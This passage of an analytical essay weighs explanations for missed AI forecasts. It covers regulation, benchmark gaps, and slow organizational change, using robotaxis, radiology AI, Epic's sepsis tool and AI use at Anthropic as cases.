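Forecasters who miss often blame regulation, and Musk added conditions such as "pending regulatory approval" to some of his forecasts. The locations of robotaxis don't support that explanation. Kothari notes that Texas and Florida have fewer restrictions than other states, yet Tesla has only about 1,300 robotaxis across all its markets. California has stricter rules, and Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, probably more than half of its national total. California's freeway ban did hold Waymo back, but the regulator was responding to a reliability problem, after cars drove into active construction zones.

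Regulation matters more in medicine. Mousa writes that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology by 2025, but most are allowed only to assist a doctor, who still has to read and sign off on the scan. A tool could therefore outperform radiologists for years without replacing any of them.

Benchmarks also leave out most of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to doctors and patients, overseeing scans and teaching. Software that halved the interpretation time would save 18 percent of a radiologist's working time, and hospitals could use that time to order more scans. Brooks argued that forecasters overlook the other tasks because they confuse performance with competence. When a person can do one hard thing, we can usually infer what else they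 can do, but this inference fails for a machine, which may read scans very well without knowing what a patient is.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the time that organizations need to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that in fields where errors are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals had adopted the tool quickly and it didn't work, so the example fits the reliability explanation at least as well as their own.

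In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the argument to account for more capable systems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will limit its effects more than capability will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where anyone can check success and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Because benchmarks have to consist of tasks that someone can check, this gap would explain why test scores rise faster than forecast while useful work arrives later than forecast.

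Robotaxis are evidence against the view of Kapoor and colleagues that institutions slow the adoption of technology. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that weekly rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Once the product worked, people took it up within months. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, despite the cars being safer than human drivers, but the long delay in the 2010s came before there was a product to resist. Growth has since slowed, which partly supports their view. Waymo has not reported a higher round number of weekly rides since March, and in the third quarter 47.9 percent of its California miles had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand.

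Anthropic's engineers also changed how they work within about two years, and AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that AI spreads most easily in an AI company, because its staff believe in the product and can check code by running it. Passengers can also use driverless taxis without reorganizing a workplace, but a hospital has to rewrite contracts, insurance terms and staff rotas before better AI for reading scans changes how many people it employs.

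In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be a reason to check the argument, but it isn't evidence against it. Of the four cases here, slow organizations explain radiology well and are a plausible explanation for office jobs. They explain little about cars, where the technology itself was late, or about code at Anthropic, where there were almost no obstacles.
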